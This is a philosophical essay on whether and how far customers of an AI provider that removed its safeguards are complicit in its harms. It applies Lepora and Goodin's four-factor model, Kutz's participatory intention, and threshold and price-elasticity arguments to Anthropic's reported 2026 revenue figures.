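Bazargan-Forward describes a case that is harder for any causal view to explain. A villain collects donations to hire an assassin and receives far more than he needs, so one criminal's donation is never spent. The murder might have happened at the same time and in the same way without it, yet most people would want to hold this donor responsible for the murder as well as for trying to help. This is a difficulty for Petersson's view, but a smaller one when the view is applied to AI customers, because a provider pools its revenue and plans on the total. The larger problem in applying it to them is that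 nearly every customer meets his condition, as with the NESS test, so the important differences between customers must depend on something else.

### Joint wrongdoers, contributors and associates

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin give the most detailed account of these differences. They divide the people around a wrong into three groups.

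Joint wrongdoers, or co-principals, carry out part of the wrong itself. In a bank robbery they include the lookout and the getaway driver as well as the people holding the guns. Contributors help to cause the wrong without committing any of it, and only they are complicit in the strict sense. Some, called collaborators, go along with the wrongdoer's plan. A third group has a dubious connection to the wrong but no effect on it. Its members may connive at the wrong by letting it pass, condone it by forgiving it, consort with the wrongdoer socially, or be close by. If their conduct encourages the wrongdoer to repeat the wrong, they become contributors too.

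The first two groups can be hard to tell apart among technology firms. Joseph Reagle (2018) applies the distinction to surveillance in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to what others later do with it, while consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are joint wrongdoers.

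Lepora and Goodin don't discuss AI companies, but their groups fit the provider that removed its safeguards fairly well:

| | Most likely place | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host that sells the model and owns a stake in the provider | Major contributor | A joint wrongdoer if its executives helped to plan the removal |
| Integrator | Contributor | A joint wrongdoer if it asked for the safeguards to go so that its own product would hold users longer |
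| School district | Minor contributor | An associate if it only ran a free trial that gave the provider no useful data or publicity |
| Free user | Very minor contributor or mere associate | A clearer contributor if the provider trains on the user's chats or uses its user numbers to attract investors |

The school district pays the provider, while the free user may cost it money, though both use its model every day and may feel equally close to it. A customer can also belong in different groups for different wrongs. If the cloud host helped to plan the removal of the safeguards but had nothing to do with how the provider trained the model, it would be a joint wrongdoer in the removal and at most a contributor to the training.

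### Four factors

Lepora and Goodin hold that a contributor's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

**Badness** is how bad the wrong is, which is separate from how much the wrongdoer is to blame. In Lepora and Goodin's example, Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. An accomplice can therefore be more blameworthy than the principal. If the provider's managers had honestly misread their own data, and the cloud host had read it correctly and said nothing, the host might be more to blame than the provider.

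**Responsibility** has three parts: acting voluntarily, knowing that one is contributing, and knowing that what one contributes to is wrong. Ignorance is no defence if the contributor could and should have found out. If any part is missing altogether, the contributor is not to blame.

**Contribution** is the most complicated factor. Lepora and Goodin begin with centrality. They list the ways the wrong could happen, weight each by its probability, and calculate the proportion in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose that if the provider serves its unsafe chatbot to millions of people, there is a 70% chance that it will need this cloud host, a 20% chance that it will use a rival, and a 10% chance that it will build its own data centre. The host's centrality is then 0.7. A district's fee is necessary only in the unlikely event that the provider's budget would otherwise fall just short.

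A contribution also counts for more if few other decisions separate it from the wrong, or if nobody can reverse it. A cloud host can't easily take back an investment it has already made, whereas a school district with a monthly subscription can stop next month. It also matters whether the contributor helped make the plan or only followed it.

Lepora and Goodin, unlike Gardner, judge all this by what the contributor could have expected at the time. On their account, a back-up assassin who waits on a roof but never has to fire is complicit, because the first assassin's gun might have jammed. On Gardner's account, she is complicit only if her presence actually helped or encouraged the first assassin. Lepora and Goodin's approach is more useful to a school district deciding whether to sign a contract, since the district can't know what effect its money will have. But if parents later accuse the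 district of complicity in particular deaths, they should have to show that its money contributed to those deaths.

**Shared purpose** comes in degrees. Some contributors want exactly what the wrongdoer wants, while others want only the money and would prefer that the wrong never happened.

### The formula

Lepora and Goodin describe blameworthiness as a function of these four factors. Reagle's summary of their book reconstructs the function as an equation:

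**CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)**

CB is the blameworthiness of the complicit act, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness of the wrong, CF the contribution factor and SP the extent of shared purpose. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 1. The school district scores only 0.5 for responsibility because it had little time to research its supplier, and the cloud host scores high for shared purpose because, as an investor, it also wanted longer conversations.

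| | RF | BF | CF | SP | RF × BF × CF | RF × SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Integrator | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.192 | 0.08 | about 0.27 |
| Cloud host and investor | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.45 | about 0.95 |

Total guilt would be a score of 2, for an accomplice with a 1 in every column. The host's score is a little under half of that.

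A zero for responsibility (RF) makes the whole complicity score zero, which is right for a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. A zero for contribution is harder to handle, because the second half of the equation can still be positive. A columnist who cheers the provider on but has no effect on it would seem to get a positive score for complicity. Lepora and Goodin would not accept this, since they think that someone who contributes nothing isn't complicit. They could reply that the columnist has no contribution to be responsible for, so RF is zero as well. This works, but it requires people to decide who is a contributor before they use the equation.

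A more serious problem is that the equation multiplies contribution by badness but not shared purpose. It makes sense to count shared purpose separately from the size of the contribution, because someone who gives ten dollars to a murderer out of enthusiasm for the murder is much worse than the size of the gift suggests. But that doesn't justify counting it separately from badness. Suppose a marketing firm wholeheartedly helps the provider to send people emails they didn't ask for. With scores of 1, 0.05, 0.7 and 1, the firm gets 0.035 + 1, or about 1.04, which makes it more blameworthy than the cloud host that helped to cause several deaths.

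A simple repair is to multiply everything by badness:

**CB = RF × BF × (CF + SP)**

The marketing firm now gets 0.085, and the school district stays at 0.02. The integrator falls slightly to about 0.26, and the cloud host falls to about 0.86. This version is optional, but it avoids treating enthusiasm for a trivial wrong as worse than major help with a terrible one.

It is also unclear what purpose the cloud host must share with the provider. The provider wanted longer conversations and was willing to put users at risk to get them, but it did not want anyone to die. If shared purpose means wanting the deaths, the host's SP is zero and its score under the original equation drops from 0.95 to 0.50. If it means wanting growth at the expense of safety, an SP of 0.5 may be too low. Almost half of the host's score therefore depends on how someone describes the provider's aim, and the same problem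 will arise whenever a provider is reckless rather than malicious.

The numbers are even less reliable, because multiplying them makes sense only if a wrong that scores 0.8 is twice as bad as one that scores 0.4, and nobody can measure that. The ranking in the table is more reliable. The cloud host scores at least as high as the integrator on every factor, and the integrator at least as high as the school district, so any sensible formula would give the same order as common sense.

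The formula is least reliable when the factors conflict, which is when people most need help. Suppose a district knows everything about the provider's conduct, so that its RF is 1, while a naive integrator's is only 0.1. With the other scores unchanged, the original equation gives the district 0.04 and the integrator 0.034. If the integrator's RF were 0.12, its score would be higher than the district's. The reviewer Hugo Slim (2013) called the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would really help organisations to think through their predicament. That seems fair. A school board that works through the four factors will probably notice something it had missed, but it should then disregard the total.

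### Knowing about the wrong, or wanting it

In the formula, shared purpose adds to blame, but some lawyers think nobody is an accomplice without it. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a man sold counterfeit notes to a second man, who sold them to a third. Judge Learned Hand held that the first seller was not an accomplice to the third man's possession of the notes, because an accomplice must want the crime to succeed. Other lawyers think knowingly helping is enough. Bazargan-Forward describes a third position, in which the required state of mind depends on the crime.

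A school district's money also passes through several intermediaries, and the district doesn't want the provider to endanger anyone. Neither the district nor most other AI customers would be accomplices on Hand's view.

Lepora and Goodin think that knowledge is enough for moral complicity. Someone who hands Sam a match, knowing that he will use it to kill a man, can't avoid blame by saying he only meant to give Sam a match. A person can also contribute to a project without joining it, as when someone gives money to a Boy Scout at the door without becoming a Scout. Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for complicity. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental, and the contributor must know, or be culpable for not knowing, both that it contributes to the other party's act and that the act is wrong.

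Lepora and Goodin argue that contributors intend their own contributions, in reply to the objection that people are responsible only for what they intend. A donor who signs a cheque for a warlord does so intentionally, even if the donor hopes that the warlord won't buy weapons. The provider in the example is guilty even though it didn't want anyone to die. If its accomplices had to want the deaths to be complicit, they would need a worse state of mind than the main wrongdoer.

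Supporters of the purpose requirement can reply that accomplices need only have wanted the provider to remove the safeguards. That would cover a cloud host that pressed for longer conversations. But it would clear a host that knew exactly what was happening, didn't care either way and kept renting out the servers, even though that host seems to bear some responsibility.

The stronger objection is that a test based on knowledge makes too many people complicit. Even the provider's electricity company can learn about the provider's conduct from the news. Lepora and Goodin can reply that meeting their conditions only means having a case to answer, and that the company may be able to answer it briefly. It supplies every other building on the street in the same way, and may have a legal duty to do so. But most people hear "complicit" as an accusation rather than a request for an explanation. Slim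 still sees a benefit in the low threshold, since organisations that recognise their complicity early can act before they are committed to a damaging course. A school district, for example, will find it much easier to think about its provider before it has built three years of lessons around the chatbot.

The two standards suit different purposes. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accomplices*, the law punishes helpers and principals equally, so it has good reason to require that a helper intended the crime to succeed. Moral blame, however, can be very slight. If a school district can bear a fiftieth of the blame that a cloud host does, there is less reason to require that it intended the wrong before blaming it at all.

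### When the complicit choice is right

In July 1994, cholera broke out among Rwandan refugees in the camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire. The forces that had carried out the genocide controlled the camps and used the refugees as human shields. The UN refugee agency put militia leaders in charge of listing who should receive food, which made it easy for those leaders to divert food. Aid organisations that brought food and medicine saved lives but also knowingly strengthened the militias.

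Lepora and Goodin conclude that the aid organisations were complicit, but that providing medical help at the height of the epidemic was still the right thing to do. They don't defend everything that happened in the camps. They think the worst contribution was setting up the camps without separating the militias from the civilians, because the militias could not have used the refugees as they did if the two groups had been separated. They also think that aid organisations should refuse to help where the harm from their complicity would outweigh the good.

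Mellema, by contrast, treats blameless complicity as a contradiction in terms, so on his usage aid workers who did nothing blameworthy were not complicit. Gardner also thinks that at least some questions of justification come before the decision to call someone an accomplice. The dispute is partly about words, but Lepora and Goodin's usage has a practical advantage. A hospital that continues to use an unsafe provider's life-saving chatbot may be right to do so, but it is still helping the provider. It therefore has a reason to look for a replacement and press for better safeguards, which it might overlook if it did not consider itself complicit.

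Slim expects some readers to find this approach too liberal or too concerned with consequences. Almost any customer can name some good that its chatbot does, but Lepora and Goodin's defence requires that contributing to the wrong be the only way to achieve a greater good. The hospital might pass this test, but a school district with an equally good and safer alternative would not.

The weighing can also be harder than it looks. Lepora and Goodin argue that a doctor should respect a torture victim's wish for treatment, even if treatment makes the doctor complicit in further torture. The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Complicity and Torture* (2016), objects that torture may leave victims too disoriented to express wishes that are really their own. He adds that the torturers would stop any one doctor from getting to know a victim, and that they control the situation too tightly for the doctor to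 act independently. In their 2017 reply, Lepora and Goodin accept these cautions and add that the doctor can't ask the victim's family or be sure what would be best for the victim.

In the camps, the refugees who needed the medicine were also the people the militias were abusing, so the aid organisations were largely weighing benefits and harms to the same group. A hospital's chatbot benefits its patients, while the provider's consumer product endangers other people. The hospital can ask its patients whether they want the chatbot, but however much they value it, they can't accept that danger on behalf of a suicidal teenager in another city.

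## What a customer gives a provider and whether it makes a difference

A hospital that weighs the benefit to its own patients against the risk to a teenager in another city needs to know how much its business with the provider adds to that risk. It may add almost nothing, since a large provider has millions of other customers and losing one might make no noticeable difference. But the hospital gives the provider more than fees, and some of what it gives is hard for anyone else to supply.

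### What customers supply

The most obvious contribution is revenue, which pays for the computers that run the current models and, if anything is left over, for research on the next ones. Some of it also goes to other companies. According to *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026), Microsoft receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, so if a school district pays OpenAI $100,000, about $20,000 goes to Microsoft.

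Investors treat revenue as evidence of demand. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that the company raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. At about the same time, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) put the company on track for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue. Investors were adding about $1.30 for every dollar that customers would pay in a year. A hospital with a $1 million contract can't conclude that it brought in another $1.3 million, because investors were betting on growth and would have invested about as much without that contract. But a customer that counts only its fees probably underestimates its financial contribution.

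Customers may also supply data. De Fine Licht (2025) points out in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* that students' writing is attractive to AI companies because people wrote it. A contract that bars the provider from training on a customer's material greatly reduces this contribution. The provider will still learn from the customer's complaints where its product fails, though that may make the product safer.

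A company that gives its staff or clients access to a model helps the provider sell it. Sacra reports that the consulting firm Deloitte has made Anthropic's model Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and that its competitor PwC builds Claude into work for clients. Amazon and Google distribute Anthropic's models on a larger scale. Both resell them through their cloud marketplaces and own stakes in the company (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

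Some customers help a provider mostly through their reputation. VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* lists the European Parliament among Claude's users. Its fees can hardly matter to a company of Anthropic's size, but a cautious buyer may assume that a parliament checked the supplier thoroughly, and that assumption helps the provider even if it is wrong.

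Finally, customers make other people depend on the provider. Once a city's hospitals run their appointments through one model and the staff have forgotten the old system, a government will hesitate to order the provider to switch the model off. Each hospital without a fallback makes that order a little more disruptive. This is the only contribution a hospital can mostly withhold while remaining a customer, by keeping a replacement ready and testing it occasionally.

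### Five large customers and forty million small ones

Anthropic has released unusually detailed figures because it plans to sell shares to the public. It filed the amended version of its prospectus, Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, on 2 November 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company took in almost $17 billion in the three months to September, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Sacra's figures for the twelve months to September show how unevenly customers contribute:

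| Spending in the year | Number of customers | Combined spending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | More than 11,900 | $26.1 billion (74%) | About $2.2 million |
| Less than $100,000 | About 40 million | About $9.2 billion (26%) | About $230 |

More than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million. A hospital with a $1 million contract would rank near 2,000th out of 40 million customers, but would still supply only about one in every 35,000 dollars the provider receives.

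Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue from January to September, an average of about $1.7 billion each, though none supplied more than a tenth, Sacra reports. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025. A draft prospectus that reached the press put two unnamed customers at 12% each, or about $550 million each, according to the Chinese journalist 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. Some investors had guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that also let users choose models from Anthropic's competitors.

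These customers could leave quickly. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that charges for actual usage made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that many contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether it uses it or not. An integrator that supplies 5% of a provider's revenue can't seriously claim that leaving would change nothing, but a hospital or a small software firm can, and it has two quite different arguments for doing so.

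### Too small, or too easy to replace

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter from the excuse that somebody else would make it anyway. A talented chemist who takes a job developing weapons can't say that the work is trivial, but might say that the laboratory would otherwise hire someone just as good. A parliament that lends its name to a provider is in the opposite position, because its fees are small but there may be no other parliament ready to take its place.

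Replaceability clearly matters to what someone should do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined four people whose combined weight on a platform will lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person is ready to step onto the platform. Parfit concluded that the rescuer should leave, because the miners will survive either way and the ten others will die if the rescuer stays. Giving each person on the platform a quarter of the credit would wrongly favor staying, since a quarter of the miners is 25 lives. By the same reasoning, a hospital shouldn't divide the harm its provider does by the number of customers and treat the result as the harm it would prevent by leaving. If another customer would fully replace it, leaving would protect nobody, and its patients would lose the chatbot.

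People often claim this defence too easily. A new customer replaces an old one only if it would not have signed up otherwise. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That growth would hide the loss of a hospital, but most of the new customers would have come whether or not the hospital left. A hospital that claims to be replaceable has to explain why its departure would bring in a customer that would otherwise have stayed away. The usual explanations are that the provider has run out of capacity or that its price would fall.

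Glover rejected the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, though no single bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone's meal. It would be absurd to conclude that the bandits did nothing wrong the second week.

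Parfit's version has a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. He concluded that an act that makes nobody noticeably worse off may still be wrong, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Payments to a reckless provider could be such a set, so a customer can't dismiss its contribution just because it is small. But a hospital still needs some estimate of its contribution's effect to compare it with the good that the chatbot does for its patients.

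### Thresholds and slack

Shelly Kagan offered a way to estimate the effect of a single purchase in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but every 25th triggers another order. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing a farmer to raise 25 more. On average, that comes to one more chicken raised for each chicken bought.

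An AI provider may also expand in steps. Suppose every further $1 billion of revenue leads it to build another data centre and train another dangerous system. If the hospital has no idea how close the provider is to the next step, its chance of tipping one is its payment divided by $1 billion:

| Customer | Yearly payment | Chance of tipping an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Typical small customer | $230 | About 1 in 4.3 million |
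| Small software firm | $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hospital | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large company | $10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Very large integrator | $1.7 billion | Certain to tip at least one |

If each expansion leads to ten serious injuries on average, the hospital's payment causes 0.01 injuries in expectation, because it has a one in a thousand chance of causing all ten and otherwise causes none. The expected harm is the same as if every dollar did a small amount of harm.

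In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), Mark Budolfson objects that stocks, waste and ordinary fluctuations in real supply chains can absorb a single purchase, so its expected effect is far below the average. A shopper with reason to think that sales are nowhere near a threshold shouldn't assume a 1 in 25 chance of crossing it.

Whether this helps the hospital depends on how well it can predict the provider's revenue. Suppose its forecast errors follow a bell curve, and there is still a threshold at every $1 billion. The hospital's chance of tipping one is then as follows:

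| Standard deviation of the forecast error | Forecast falls exactly on a threshold | Forecast falls halfway between two |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | About 1 in 985 | About 1 in 1,015 |
| $100 million | About 1 in 250 | About 1 in 34 million |

A hospital with precise information might learn that it is almost certainly harmless this year, or that it is four times as dangerous as Kagan's average. With rougher information, the average is about right wherever the thresholds lie. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion in successive quarters, and a hospital's finance office is unlikely to be able to predict the next figure to within $100 million. Budolfson's objection is therefore weaker for a provider growing this fast than for a butcher with steady sales.

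The argument from slack is stronger if the provider doesn't depend on revenue from month to month. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Sacra puts the payments due over the following year on its purchase commitments and leases at $69.8 billion. A company with that much money won't cancel a data centre because one hospital stops buying from it. But Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, and it told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. The cash probably delays the effect of lost revenue by a year or two but doesn't remove it.

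In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have happened without it. This depends on whether, at the time of the act, the result could still fail to come about partly because too few people act the same way. Someone who votes for a candidate who wins by thousands of votes has helped to elect her if the result was still open when they voted. Similarly, a customer who leaves a provider could help to make it restore its safeguards, even if it would have restored them without losing that customer.

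This is a good reply to a hospital that calls its departure pointless because it can't be decisive, but only if Nefsky's condition holds. If the provider has a waiting list and would fill the hospital's place at once, the departure may be superfluous in her sense as well. Her account also settles only whether an act helps, and a hospital that would harm twenty patients by leaving needs to know how much leaving would help.

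### What happens to the price

When some customers leave, the provider has spare computing power and may lower its price to sell it. If it does, other customers buy more and replace part of the lost usage, but the provider earns less from everyone.

The size of these effects depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, εd, is the percentage by which usage falls when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, εs, is the percentage by which the amount on offer rises when the price rises by 1%. Suppose customers who make up a share δ of demand leave. Let p be the resulting proportional change in price and q the proportional change in total usage. For small changes, supply and demand give two equations:

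**q = εs·p**

**q = −δ − εd·p**

Setting them equal gives the change in price:

**p = −δ/(εs + εd)**

Putting this back into the supply equation gives the change in usage:

**q = −δ·εs/(εs + εd)**

Revenue is price times usage, so for small changes its proportional change is p + q:

**p + q = −δ·(1 + εs)/(εs + εd)**

If the elasticity of supply (εs) is 0.5, the elasticity of demand (εd) is 1.5, and customers with 1% of demand leave, the price falls by 0.5%. Remaining and new customers then use 0.75% more, so total usage falls by only 0.25%. Revenue falls by 0.75% because both price and usage are lower. Other customers have replaced three quarters of the lost usage but only a quarter of the lost revenue.

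Different elasticities give very different results. All of these are for a departure of 1% of demand:

| | εs | εd | Price | Usage | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.50% | −0.25% | −0.75% |
| Capacity is easy to add or cut | 5 | 1.5 | −0.15% | −0.77% | −0.92% |
| Capacity is fixed | 0 | 1.5 | −0.67% | 0 | −0.67% |
| Capacity is fixed and other customers barely respond to price | 0 | 0.5 | −2.00% | 0 | −2.00% |

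In the last row, the provider loses twice as much as the departing customers paid it, because it has to cut the price for everyone before anybody takes up the spare capacity. The provider loses more than those customers paid whenever εd is below 1.

The model assumes a competitive market with one product and one price, which moves freely until supply equals demand. It also assumes that the changes are small, and that other customers don't care who else uses the product. Large AI providers fit this only roughly. They set their own prices, sell several models and give their biggest customers private discounts. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, so prices do move. But one hospital leaving didn't cause those cuts. For a single small customer, the formula describes an average effect, which in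 practice might be a tiny chance of causing a price cut.

### When computing power is scarce

The rows with fixed capacity are the most relevant while providers can't get enough computers. Franzen reports that Anthropic has sometimes sought more computing power than cloud companies would supply. If the provider already runs every machine it can get, those machines keep running after the hospital leaves, and other customers use them, perhaps at a slightly lower price. If the freed machines go to the consumer app, a hospital that leaves to reduce the number of vulnerable people talking to the provider's chatbot could increase that number.

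The provider can also give the machines the hospital was using to its own researchers. If the hospital worries that the provider is building dangerous systems too fast, this is the opposite of what the hospital wanted. But the provider would have less income to buy machines next year, so leaving could speed up the research slightly at first and slow it down later.

A provider that is short of computing capacity can do things other than raise prices. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that without enough capacity, the company must limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive computing power elsewhere. The replaceability argument is strongest if the company delays new customers, because when the hospital leaves, the next customer in the queue takes its place at the same price, and neither usage nor revenue falls.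 If the company has instead been buying expensive extra capacity, it can buy less when the hospital leaves, and total usage falls.

The effect on usage should also grow over time. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so supply barely responds to price within a month but may respond a good deal over five years. A hospital that signs a long contract helps justify that construction, even if its usage doesn't change how many machines run today.

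### Customers that cost more than they pay

Losing a customer doesn't hurt a provider if the customer cost more than it paid. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 251% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. These figures include research, so they don't show that the company lost money on its customers even in 2025. Still, a subscriber who pays $200 a month and uses $500 worth of computing power leaves the provider $300 worse off that month.

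The provider has reasons to keep subscribers it loses money on. They may pay more later, tell their employers about the product, or add to the growth that impresses investors. Their main contribution is therefore to help attract other people's money. The provider is keeping its price low in order to grow, so it would be odd to treat heavy use as a way of draining its funds.

How much a provider loses when a profitable customer leaves also depends on how much it saves by no longer serving that customer. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million, and the provider could serve it with computing power that costs $400,000 under long-term contracts or $900,000 rented at short notice. If the provider has been renting extra machines at short notice, it will give those up first and lose only $100,000. If it has only long-term capacity, which it must pay for anyway, it loses the full $1 million unless it can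 sell that capacity to someone else. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. As it does so, each departing customer could cost it more.

### The rival's gain

Organisations that leave an AI provider usually switch to another, so any harm they support at the new provider has to be subtracted from the harm they prevent at the old one. Suppose the old provider does ten units of harm for each extra $1 million it receives and the new one does eight. If each provider's revenue changes by three quarters of the customer's payment, moving $1 million prevents 7.5 units of harm and adds 6, for a net benefit of 1.5. Switching from a reckless image generator to a careful one might keep nearly all of the benefit of leaving, while switching between two companies racing to build the same dangerous systems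 might keep very little. If the new provider was behind in that race, the extra money could also make the race closer.

Customers do move between providers. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to spending data that Axios cites. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, according to Sacra. Spellbook's reason was commercial, and a provider that loses a customer over safety may assume that the reason was commercial too unless the customer explains why it left.

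### Whether one university matters

De Fine Licht uses the claim that one customer makes no difference to answer people who want universities to ban or heavily restrict students' use of AI because of its energy use, the exploitation of workers and other harms. On energy, he argues that companies train general-purpose models for the whole world, so a single university that keeps its students off them doesn't stop the training. He adds that training GPT-4 took about as much electricity as 2,000 American households use in a year, in a country with about 145 million homes, and that newer models are becoming more efficient. A ban might not even reduce use, because students may carry on in secret.

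De Fine Licht considers three replies. Parfit would say that imperceptible contributions can still be wrong. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's work suggests that the university might at least raise the risk of harm, and John Broome argues that raising the probability of harm can matter even when no harm results. De Fine Licht answers that one university's effect on the climate is too small to be significant, and that its contribution to the risk is "effectively zero". He allows that water might be an exception, since data centres need it for cooling and students' use could affect how much they need.

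He is right that a university doesn't cause the training of a model that already exists. But its fees help pay for the next one, and "effectively zero" is an odd answer to an argument about expected harm. A university should compare its share of AI's effect on the climate with the benefit of its own use, rather than with the total effect. If the share is tiny, that benefit is tiny too. His conclusion about energy is probably still right, because the expected harm from the electricity seems small compared with the benefit of a useful tool for thousands of students.

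His argument also applies fairly well to harm from a provider's other products, such as a companion app that endangers teenagers, because one university's money makes very little difference.

It extends less well to catastrophic risk, because a tiny share of an enormous harm can be large. Suppose a provider earns $50 billion a year, and its research carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a billion people. That is a million expected deaths a year. Suppose also that 1% more revenue would raise the chance of disaster by only a tenth of 1% of its current value. A university that pays $1 million supplies one fifty-thousandth of the revenue. If three quarters of its payment makes a lasting difference to the provider's income, the university adds 1.5 expected deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and the true figure could be a thousand times lower. But a university that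 accepted numbers anything like these could not claim that its payment had no effect.

Nobody knows whether more money for a given provider raises or lowers the risk, and this supports de Fine Licht's conclusion better than the small size of a customer's contribution does. If the careful developers are right about their bet, a university that pays one of them may be making everyone slightly safer. Income from ordinary customers could also help a provider enforce its own rules, because the provider can more easily afford to lose customers who break them. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But the same income from ordinary customers may also fund a faster race between AI developers. If a university thinks both outcomes are equally likely, the expected effect of its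 payments is close to zero, however high the stakes, but a university that thinks its provider is reckless can't use this defence.

De Fine Licht also considers whether a university could matter by influencing others. If it allows AI freely, competing universities may follow, and its graduates may take an uncritical attitude to AI into their jobs. He doubts that this justifies a ban, because it depends on several assumptions about how other people will respond. Those assumptions are more plausible for some universities than for others. A small college that adopts a chatbot after everyone else probably influences nobody. But if a famous university is the first to sign with a provider, and nine others sign only because it did, its decision has brought the provider ten contracts.

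## Taking part when it changes nothing

Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, uses two cases to test the idea that complicity requires making a difference. In the first, Aisha is about to buy an embroidered dress from a cart in a shopping mall when the owner tells her that he keeps child slaves who make the dresses. In the second, Carla finds similar dresses, also made by enslaved children, at Big Box, a national chain that would stock just as many whether or not she bought one. If complicity required making a difference, Aisha could avoid complicity with slavery by buying her dress at Big Box. A university worried about reckless AI providers could similarly avoid complicity by always choosing the largest one.

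Katz concludes that Carla is still a cause of what the chain does, though a very small one. Other philosophers base complicity on what people intend, what they know, the roles they hold or what their conduct communicates, rather than on effects.

### Joining in

Christopher Kutz holds that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the participants do together, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. He calls this the Complicity Principle. It relies on participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something a group does together. If one friend buys the cheese for a picnic and another buys the wine, both are authors of the picnic, even though each made only one of the purchases.

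*Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz 2000) likewise treats the Dresden firestorm as something the airmen who bombed the city did together. Peter Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, would not accuse any one airman of homicide, but he thinks there would be something morally wrong with an airman who didn't care what had happened because his own plane made no difference. The airman owes regret and self-examination that someone at home in Iowa that night does not.

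An AI company's joint development partner can also have a participatory intention. Suppose a hospital group and a provider build a health chatbot for the public, sharing engineers and revenue. They agree to release it before they finish testing it. The hospital group intends to do its part in the release, so on Kutz's view it is accountable for the release as a whole, even if the provider could have released the chatbot alone.

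An ordinary buyer seems different. A bank that pays for a model to summarise contracts wants summaries, and it may not know what the provider plans to build next. In *Problematic Accountability*, a later chapter of the same book, Kutz counts contracts among the ways people act together, but a contract with a provider makes only the supply of the service a joint undertaking. In relation to everything else the provider does, the bank is more like the individual polluters in that chapter, who don't intend to take part in a collective act of pollution.

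Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, reaches a similar conclusion about people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. The companies commit the wrong, and shoppers don't buy T-shirts to take part in it. She considers whether shoppers might instead be taking part in a collective failure to resist sweatshops, but hardly anyone buys a T-shirt to contribute to that failure. She makes an exception for companies with a few very influential customers, such as haute couture houses. An integrator that supplies several percent of a provider's revenue and negotiates features before their release is more like a couture client than a T-shirt buyer.

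One of Kutz's examples helps with the cases in between. Miriam, a pacifist, does research in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department, and her work will probably end up in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that she can't limit her intention to the lab, because her activities don't make sense apart from the funder's goal. University researchers who take a provider's money to make its chatbot hold users' attention longer are in Miriam's position, whatever they think of the product. A school that buys the same chatbot for maths lessons is in a different position, because the lessons make sense without the provider's plans.

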